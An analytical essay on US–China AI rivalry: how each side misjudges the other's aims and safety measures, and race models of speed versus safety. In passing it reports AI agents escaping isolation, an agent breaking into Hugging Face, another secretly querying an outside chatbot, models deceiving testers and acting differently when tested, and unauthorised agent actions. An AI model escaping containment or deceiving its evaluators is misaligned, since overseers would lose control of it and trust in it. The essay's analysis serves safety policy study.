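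The rise in publications does not by itself show that the Chinese researchers misjudged DeepMind, because a program that could master Go might have impressed any army, even one that considered DeepMind entirely private. The evidence that the researchers linked DeepMind to the state comes from what they wrote, and that link was not necessarily a mistake. Governments can buy what companies make, and Patell and Guest mention that the Pentagon has since awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers would have been wrong only if they thought that Washington directed DeepMind's work or could use it at will.

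If they did think so, mirror imaging is a natural explanation, because a Chinese technology company has to expect that the state may call on it. Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao's response to President Trump's September 2026 order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" may be a milder case. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang objected that AI had brought few productivity gains outside the technology sector, especially in America. He may well be right, but he judges the American effort by how widely the economy benefits, which is the aim of Chinese policy. An American who expects superintelligence to decide everything would not worry much about slow gains in other industries.

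### Seeing a plan where there are many actors

Jervis explained such judgments differently. In his 1968 article on misperception, he proposed that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Heuer took up the idea in the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999). A government's actions often result from blunders, coincidences, badly executed orders or bargains between departments. Analysts know this, but a single plan makes a more coherent story, and proof of these other causes usually emerges only years later, when officials publish memoirs and archives open.

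Both explanations account for the Chinese interpretation of AlphaGo, but they predict different American views of Chinese companies. If Americans assume that China is organised like the United States, they would regard DeepSeek as an independent business. If all observers exaggerate how centralised a rival is, Americans would instead see DeepSeek as directed by the Chinese government.

Many American writers do see Beijing's influence in Chinese AI. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, a columnist in The Hill linked it with China's strategy of fusing civilian and military technology. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in China, writes that Washington tends to view Chinese AI as a state-directed monolith.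 His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) describes companies that compete to survive. They give their models away for different commercial reasons: Alibaba to sell cloud services, for instance, and DeepSeek to attract researchers. In Graylin's account, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

So Jervis's hypothesis better explains mistakes about how a rival is organised, because it fits observers in both countries, but mirror imaging better explains mistakes about what the rival wants. Believing that China is centralised gives no reason to think that it wants AGI in particular. An American can easily make both mistakes at once by assuming that a unified Chinese state shares the goal of American companies. They would then mistake DeepSeek's ambition to build AGI for Beijing's.

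This is only a rough test. An enemy image also includes the belief that the enemy's leaders act as one, so hostility could explain the American view even if people have no general tendency to exaggerate centralisation. The view may also be partly correct, since Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake, and that it has recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

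### What the Chinese army buys

Military contracts are some of the best public evidence of how close Chinese companies are to the state. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 army notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The contracts ranged from language models and drones to logistics systems. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

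Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers. Most were not under American sanctions.

But the traditional suppliers still dominated the larger orders. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence industry. Among the repeat suppliers, state-owned companies won contracts worth $243 million, compared with $101 million for the companies that reported no state ownership. The state-owned companies' average contract was more than four times as large.

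These figures are evidence against the view, which an American might hold, that Chinese private companies are ordinary businesses that stay out of military work. The bidding also looks more like a market in which the army is an attractive customer than a state simply giving orders. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts, and companies without reported state ownership won about 61 percent of those for which the notices name them as bidders, about the same proportion as state-owned companies. However, the notices do not record all losing bids. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the pattern.

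Secret purchases are missing from the data, and many companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The contracts with published values total only $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military spending, and most were small. They also provide little evidence about the companies with the most advanced models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. But anyone can download those models, so the army can use them without DeepSeek's help or consent.

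### The opposite error

An analyst who has learned to distrust mirror imaging may start to assume that the rival is completely different. Qian describes a "thank god" instinct among Americans who followed Chinese AI and concluded that China saw AI only as a way to grow its economy. They were right that Beijing emphasised adoption, but some also assumed that Chinese laboratories were not attempting anything like recursive self-improvement, and so saw no reason to look closely at a company like MiniMax.

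The same thing can happen with fears. In September 2026 VandeHei wrote that China does not get worked up about rogue AI that could end humanity, and that its leaders worry most about AI turning against the regime. He had good evidence that they worry about this, including a public warning from China's spy chief. But less than two months later, *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival. That article alone does not establish what Chinese leaders fear most, but it shows that people close to them can discuss the danger in terms an American would recognise.

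Correcting one error can produce the other because "they think as we do" and "they think nothing like us" are both shortcuts that let an analyst settle many separate questions about a rival at once. An analyst who discovers that Chinese policy differs from American policy may also change their mind about Chinese engineering and Chinese fears, without having learned anything new about either. If they later read that AI writes most of MiniMax's code, they might conclude that Chinese companies are just like American ones after all, and overlook the army's contracts or the shortage of chips.

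Even close study of a rival can bias analysts. During the border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative and tended to accept Moscow's version of the border's history. The agency's China specialists thought the Chinese were only reacting to Russian arrogance. Heuer concludes that each group had absorbed the biases of the leaders it studied.

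The case for expecting similarity is stronger for some things than for others, so it is safer to ask about goals, organisation, technical work and fears separately. Rhodium Group, a research firm, warns in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* against fixating on the factors behind America's lead today, since China will rely on different strengths. The technical problems are more alike, because engineers in both countries train large models by similar methods. An American who has seen a model learn to deceive its testers therefore has good reason to expect that some Chinese models will do the same. Finding out whether Chinese developers have noticed this, and what they have done about it, requires evidence from China.

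## Why a rival cannot see, or does not believe, AI safety measures

Most AI safety work happens inside laboratories, where outsiders can rarely see it, while the growth of an AI program is visible from outside. The secrecy that protects a program from spies also hides its safety work. Many safety measures make AI more useful too, or would be easy to fake, so seeing one is weak evidence that a rival is being cautious. An observer who already sees the rival as an enemy discounts even the remaining evidence.

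### What shows from outside

Intelligence agencies can count chips, photograph data centres and test models once a company releases them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions how much they learn this way. It criticises a plan for the United States and China to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Each would need to know how far the other had got, and the plan relies heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centres to find out. But these gave little warning of DeepSeek's breakthrough, which came partly from better algorithms and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Washington could also make the opposite mistake and expect a breakthrough because China was stockpiling advanced chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

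These indicators measure a program's caution even less well than its progress. From above, a data centre looks the same whether the engineers inside are making a model stronger or checking whether it deceives them. A foreign agency will therefore see the program grow but see little of the effort to control it.

An official may then reason that a careful rival would surely have shown some sign of it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is careful. A careful rival's precautions would be visible abroad 20 percent of the time, and a reckless rival would display fake precautions 5 percent of the time. A government that sees nothing should lower its estimate only slightly, to 27 percent. But if it wrongly believes that a careful rival's precautions would be visible 80 percent of the time, it will lower its estimate to 8 percent.

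A released model gives foreigners more to examine, especially if anyone can download it, as with many Chinese models. They can test whether it refuses dangerous requests or cheats on its tasks, but they can't tell how its developers contained it during training. Releases also come late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal progress becomes visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. Holding a model back for further testing also lengthens the delay. A laboratory's caution may therefore make a rival more nervous, because the rival can't tell whether the laboratory has postponed a release to test the model or to hide a lead.

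### Secrecy and accidents

Laboratories have good reasons to hide some of their precautions. Someone who knows what sets off an alarm can avoid setting it off. An inspector who reads safety test results to check a laboratory's precautions would also learn what its models can do. AI Frontiers similarly points out that a spy who monitors a rival's progress is well placed to steal its methods. Governments have even more reason to keep everything secret if they believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate.

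This secrecy hides precautions more than accidents. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. When a containment system works, usually the only record is in the laboratory's own logs.

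Foreign observers see too many of a rival's safety failures and too few of its successes. Countries that publish their failures may look worse than countries that don't. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests, and a Chinese scholar could read about all of them. An American who hears of few such incidents in China can't tell whether Chinese models misbehave less, Chinese testers search less thoroughly or Chinese companies disclose less.

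### Measures with a second use

A government that does learn of a safety measure still has to work out its purpose. Training a model to do what its makers intend reduces the danger of losing control, but it also makes the model a better product and a more reliable weapon. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, keeps criminals from running a copy without safeguards. It also keeps China from getting the model, so a Chinese official has reason to see it as one more restriction on China.

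Cybersecurity is especially ambiguous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes giving advanced AI to the people who defend computer networks, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A program that equips American defenders could look to a foreign government like one that equips American hackers.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) applies this suspicion to American safety policy as a whole. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, discusses Anthropic's April 2026 release of its Mythos model, which went first to selected institutions and then, after the company added safeguards, to the public. In Dong's view, American institutions largely wrote the standards for judging such models, and access depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. Dong also argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier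 threshold" now serve industrial policy too, by protecting chosen companies and making export controls respectable.

Dong calls the pursuit of AI safety legitimate and crucial, and does not deny the danger. But the essay gives no figures for its claim about geopolitical camps. A cautious company would also release a dangerous model first to users it trusted, and an American company would probably know and trust more Americans than Chinese. The staged release fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

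Americans have the same difficulty with Chinese measures. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. One Chinese document, a 2024 set of security requirements for generative AI, tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also tells them to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. An American who knows about the second rule may dismiss the whole document as censorship. Part of it is, but the first rule is a warning about misaligned AI that an American laboratory could have written.

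Some measures are also easy to fake. A company can describe a technical setback as a pause for safety, and nobody outside can check the original schedule. Even honest developers can be misled by their systems. Laboratories often monitor a model by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, by Anthropic scientists among others, that found this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to limit the problem. A foreign government would have to trust both the company's honesty and its ability to tell when its model was hiding something.

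### How much an observer should learn

A safety measure is evidence that a rival is careful only to the extent that a careful rival is more likely to take it than a reckless one. Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is careful. Out of 100 such rivals, 30 would be careful and 70 reckless.

The rival now makes a public pledge to develop AI safely. Because pledges are easy to make, 90 percent of careful rivals and 70 percent of reckless ones would make one. That is 27 careful rivals and 49 reckless ones, so the estimated chance that the rival is careful rises only from 30 percent to about 36 percent (27 of 76).

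Suppose instead that the rival passes an inspection that 80 percent of careful rivals and 10 percent of reckless ones would pass. Then 24 careful rivals and 7 reckless ones pass, and the estimated chance that the rival is careful rises to about 77 percent. It would take about eight pledges to raise it as much, even if each were separate evidence, and a government that makes one false pledge would probably make eight.

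The difference can change a decision. If careful rivals hold back and reckless ones don't, the inspection raises the estimate above the two-thirds threshold for restraint in the earlier example, but the pledge doesn't.

An observer who thinks reckless rivals pass inspection as often as careful ones learns nothing from a pass. On that assumption, 24 careful and 56 reckless rivals pass, so the careful ones are still 30 percent of the 80 that pass. Someone who assumes inherent bad faith may therefore accept every fact in the inspectors' report and still not change their estimate.

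The observer could also be right, since some inspections are easy to pass, and then 30 percent is the correct answer. Anyone who calls the observer biased has to show that reckless rivals would usually fail the inspection.

Even a careful rival takes a risk by agreeing to an inspection, because one in five careful rivals fails, and failure would reduce the estimate to about 9 percent. It therefore has a reason to offer a pledge and keep the inspectors out, although the other government may take the refusal as a bad sign.

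### American pauses in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping altogether. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had caused it, and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training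 each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

A foreign government could check very little of this. It might estimate from electricity use whether a data centre was busy, but the chips could be serving customers or running smaller experiments. It doesn't know when Anthropic first planned to start, so it can't tell whether a January start was six weeks late or on schedule. The 14-day wait would probably leave no trace outside the company. The date of the next release will be public, but technical trouble, demand or a competitor's plans could also affect it.

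The best evidence would come from what Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The September essay calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An American regulator could learn a good deal from them, but Beijing would have to rely on evaluators it had no part in choosing.

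The announcement also came with statements and proposals that Chinese officials would dislike. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and repeats an earlier call to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei also asks Congress to pass three bills on chip controls. In the passage about the delay, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of such a lead.

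A suspicious Chinese official could therefore see the delay as part of an effort to stay ahead, in which the company secures its models against Chinese theft and asks its government to cut off China's supply of chips. A more generous official might reply that a company that only wanted to win would not give up six weeks when its American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind. Neither official could prove their interpretation from public evidence.

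People can have this suspicion without holding an enemy image of the United States. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) wrote about Amodei's September essay and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the company's motives look mixed to an American, distrust in Beijing is not surprising.

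OpenAI's pauses were shorter, and at least one followed a specific failure. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had halted some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some of their work but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. So even an American competitor could treat the pause as a sign of trouble at OpenAI rather than of good judgment.

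OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the longer account of a second pause. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the sequence. On 20 September an AI agent in training used a flaw in the settings of OpenAI's isolated network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

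A sceptic could use these details against OpenAI. According to Fortune, the procedures the company announced in August call for an immediate pause if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Two and a half hours is five times that limit, although the rule may not have applied to this case. But outsiders know about the gap only because OpenAI published the times. A reckless company would probably have kept quiet, so the disclosure is some evidence of care, even though it is unflattering.

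Foreign governments could confirm the July break-in from outside sources, but for the September pause they have only OpenAI's word. The internal safety group that may review these decisions and the board committee that oversees it both belong to OpenAI or its affiliated foundation. OpenAI could easily demonstrate the 35-second limit to a visitor, but the visitor still would not know whether staff would give the order in time.

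### Chinese measures in 2026

China's recent measures are mostly plans and statements, which leave different gaps in what an American observer can see. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. If the standards do cover the whole life cycle, they could apply to training and internal use, where a laboratory might lose control of a model long before the public hears of it.

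For now the announcement is a pledge. Once Beijing publishes the standards, foreigners will be able to see whether they are binding, which models they cover and what happens to a company that breaks them. They could also watch for Chinese companies that postpone a release to comply. They still couldn't see whether a laboratory had carried out the required tests or only filed the paperwork. Because earlier Chinese rules combined warnings about self-copying models with controls on speech, Americans will have to read each requirement separately to know whether it addresses dangerous models or speech.

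The *Qiushi* essay mentioned earlier, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, appeared the same month. Besides its warning about human survival, it said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. At least one American specialist noticed the essay and thought it important. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong survey *Trump on superintelligence*, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

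Foreigners can verify that the essay exists and where it appeared, but not whether China's leaders believe it. The choice of journal is some evidence that they take the subject seriously, because the leadership uses *Qiushi* to tell Party members what it wants them to think about. A more suspicious American would answer that the essay is about global governance, a field in which Beijing has just founded its own organisation, and that a warning about the most advanced models does China little harm while most of those models are American. Dodge and Hochberg, who already think China wants AI agreements to slow the country that is ahead, could easily interpret the essay the same way.

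Later events could help show which of these readings is right. If Chinese leaders share the essay's concern, it should also appear in the life-cycle standards and in what the government demands of DeepSeek, Zhipu and other developers. If it appears only in speeches to foreign audiences, the darker reading becomes more plausible.

By 2024, senior scientists and policymakers in both countries had publicly expressed concern about losing control of AI. Wasil and Durgin collected their statements that year, along with joint statements that both sides had signed. They chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the concern was. It does show that each side could have found out that the other had thought of the danger. It would have been much harder to find out whether the other side was acting on that concern.

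### What an invited reviewer could establish

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has had far better access to Anthropic than any foreign government could expect. Its experience suggests how much a good inspection would have to achieve. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

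The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

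The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who suspected that the redactions hid bad news would have been partly right. An outsider cannot tell whether secrecy conceals weak precautions or strong ones.

In November METR published a second review, this time of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed one of its early-warning thresholds. Anthropic could again remove confidential information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose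 whether Anthropic had done so and whether that affected the findings. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped. Even with that access, METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic's report lists among its own limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic and METR. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that AI developers will struggle to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

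The inspection in the example above caught 90 percent of reckless rivals. METR's doubts suggest that today's inspections would catch far fewer. If half of reckless rivals passed, 24 careful and 35 reckless ones would get through, and the observer's estimate of the chance that a rival who passed is careful would rise only from 30 to 41 percent. Even an unprejudiced observer would learn little more from such an inspection than from a pledge.

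### Warnings that look like tactics

A laboratory that discovers a danger could warn its rival directly. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines why this may fail. The model has two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a warning might persuade the rival to slow down, the rival has reason to suspect that the laboratory giving it is exaggerating the danger.

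In the model, laboratories are so afraid of losing their place in the race that they demand too much evidence of danger before they act, and even a compelling warning may then fail to produce a joint response. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence to strengthen its warning can also destroy the rival's trust in anything it shares. Warnings in the model are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

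Suppose an observer thinks a certain danger is real in 20 out of 100 cases. An honest laboratory warns of it in 18 of those 20 cases and, by mistake, in 8 of the other 80, so a warning should raise the observer's estimate from 20 to 69 percent. If the observer suspects the laboratory of warning in 40 of the 80 harmless cases because it wants competitors to slow down, the same warning raises the estimate only to 31 percent, even though the laboratory's evidence is no worse.

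The suspicion is mutual. Dodge and Hochberg think that Beijing talks about AI risk because it is behind, and Dong thinks that Washington's language of risk helps to shut out a competitor. Either view could be right about the motives of some people who issue warnings and still be wrong about the danger, since a warning that serves its author's interests can also be true.

A visible accident would be harder to dismiss, but it might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster makes the players think AI is more dangerous but leaves each with much the same reason to try to win. The disaster changes their behaviour only if it changes what they stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause. This conclusion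 depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. OpenAI did pause and rebuild its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but it stayed in the race.

Dong writes that Beijing sees a system for evaluating American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, and that Washington takes little comfort in a Chinese safety pledge, however sincere, without outside verification. Each government's position hardens the other's.

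Both positions are reasonable, because METR's reviews depended on what Anthropic was willing to share, and a foreign government can learn little about what happens inside Chinese laboratories except from official statements. Dong therefore thinks the two countries should build ways to check each other's claims now, rather than wait until they trust each other. Dong also accepts that such checks could fail, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

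## How underrating a rival's caution raises the risk from AI

A government that doubts its rival's safety measures may cut back on its own, even if it takes the danger from AI seriously. Precautions take time, and if a careless rival might finish first, hurrying can look like the responsible choice. Several mathematical models describe this tradeoff between speed and safety. Most of them cover what each side knows about the other's capability, so they must be adapted somewhat to cover one side misjudging the other's caution.

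### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

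Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, their enmity is 1, and the stronger team leads by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could overtake it by taking fewer. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, where the other team could only draw level by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could have kept its safety at 0.8 and the risk at 20 percent.

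Teams may be safer if they know less about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care if it is strong, because it expects to win anyway. Only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model gives a 33 percent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent when both know both. If neither team knows even its own, the chance is zero, since neither can tell whether skimping on safety is worth the risk. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower and winning depends more on taking risks than on capability.

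### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for some luck by adding a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead improves a state's odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and 88 percent when it is 20. In their main example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6.

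Below that level, shared knowledge makes the race safer. Cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances of winning. States that discover they are far apart also compete less, and this outweighs the added reason to hurry for states that discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster, as a trailing AI laboratory might. Both states then take less care, because each one's precautions protect it from only part of the danger.

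Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers know what progress requires, and lower when developers still have to search for ideas that work. By that reasoning, an AI race that depends mainly on computing power is more decisive than one that depends on new algorithms. But a government acts on how decisive it believes the race is, just as the generals of 1914 acted on their beliefs about war.

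### Overrating a rival's capability

States can also wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that gradually learn to use a dangerous technology more safely and decide at each stage whether to deploy it now or learn more first. A state that is somewhat behind may deploy early because it expects to lose if it waits, whereas two states that are level have less reason to hurry.

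As a result, when enmity is high and the trailing state's technology works reasonably well, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state holds back, and the danger grows as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the competition to a footrace in which runners could cheat by taking a shortcut. Those far behind give up and those who are level don't want to be caught cheating, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may decide that cheating is the only way to win.

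Close races look more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams have no time to learn and any precaution reduces a team's lead. Enmity does not make a race safer in any of the models.

Both approaches suggest that overrating a rival's capability can lead to too little safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 but thinks its lead is only 0.2 would cut its safety to 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state knows how advanced the other is, but by the same logic, a state that wrongly thinks it is slightly behind may deploy too early. If it thinks it is hopelessly behind, it may not compete at all, so a large overestimate could be safer than a small one.

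Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had four missiles, while it had 40. Even after correcting its estimate, it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The case is better evidence that governments overreact to a rival's supposed lead than that they neglect safety, since a government can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

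### Mistaking a careful rival for a careless one

A government can judge a rival's capability correctly but misjudge its caution. None of these models allows for that mistake, because each side predicts the other's caution by assuming that its rival reasons from the same facts about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model of a race to superintelligence, but leaves the study of states with different beliefs about the cost of losing control to future work.

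The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* can still illustrate the effect of this mistake. A government with no enmity toward its rival might have a program with a 95 percent chance of staying under control. If it thinks the rival's program has the same chance, it gains nothing by finishing first. If it puts the rival's chance at 75 percent, winning is worth 0.95 and losing only 0.75, so it has a reason to give up some safety for speed. If it thought the two programs were equally careful, it would need an enmity of about 0.21 to value winning over losing by the same amount. Underrating a rival's caution could therefore start a race between states that have no other quarrel.

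News that a rival is close behind can make a government hurry, but news that the rival is careful should reduce that pressure, because losing to a careful rival is less dangerous. However, a rival's precautions are harder to see from abroad than its capability. News of these precautions could also backfire with a government that wants to win for its own sake, since it might see a careful rival as slow and easy to overtake.

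An experiment suggests that people respond to how careful they think a competitor is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

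Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so or if they were falling behind. These last two findings come from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that harms both sides. Players could see what their opponent had done, but a government usually has to guess. If it wrongly assumes that its rival is cutting corners, it may become more likely to cut corners itself, as these players were after their opponent chose the unsafe option.

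### When each side thinks it is the safer one

The effect is worse when both governments make the same mistake about each other. In an illustration with invented figures, two governments care only about avoiding a loss of control. Each puts the chance of that loss at 5 percent if its own program finishes first and 25 percent if its rival's does. If the two programs are equally likely to finish first, each government estimates the total risk at 15 percent.

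Each program expects that racing would raise its odds of being first to 80 percent and its own failure rate to 10 percent. The total risk would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25, or 13 percent. Racing looks slightly safer than not racing, so both race, and their odds of being first stay even. If the true failure rate for both programs was 15 percent before the race, and racing adds five points, the total risk is now 20 percent.

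| | Risk as each government sees it | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 15% | 15% |
| **It races and its rival does not** | 13% | 19% |
| **Its rival races and it does not** | 25% | 19% |
| **Both race** | 20% | 20% |

When both race, each government correctly puts the total risk at 20 percent but is wrong about where it comes from. It attributes 15 points to its rival and five to itself, when each program really accounts for ten. A better estimate of the total would not reveal this mistake. Neither government would stop on its own, because each thinks that stopping would raise the risk to 25 percent, although it would actually lower it to 19.

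The reasoning is sound for a government that really is the safer one. If the true rates were 5 and 25 percent, that government would reduce the risk by racing alone. But both governments can't be the safer one, and each knows far more about its own precautions than about its rival's. Even a government that is right about being safer should prefer that neither side race, because the risk would then be 15 percent instead of 20.

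With these figures, racing alone looks safer to a government only if it thinks its rival's failure rate is more than about 13 points higher than its own. Evidence that lowered its estimate of the rival's rate from 25 to 18 percent would remove the safety argument for starting a race, even if the government still thought its rival was less careful.

Versions of this argument are common in public debate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes and disputes the claim that if we don't build advanced AI, others will, "especially China", and that this would be worse. That could mean that China would be more likely to lose control of the system, as in the illustration, or that it would keep control and use it badly.

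### When losing to the rival seems worse

Real governments also fear defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

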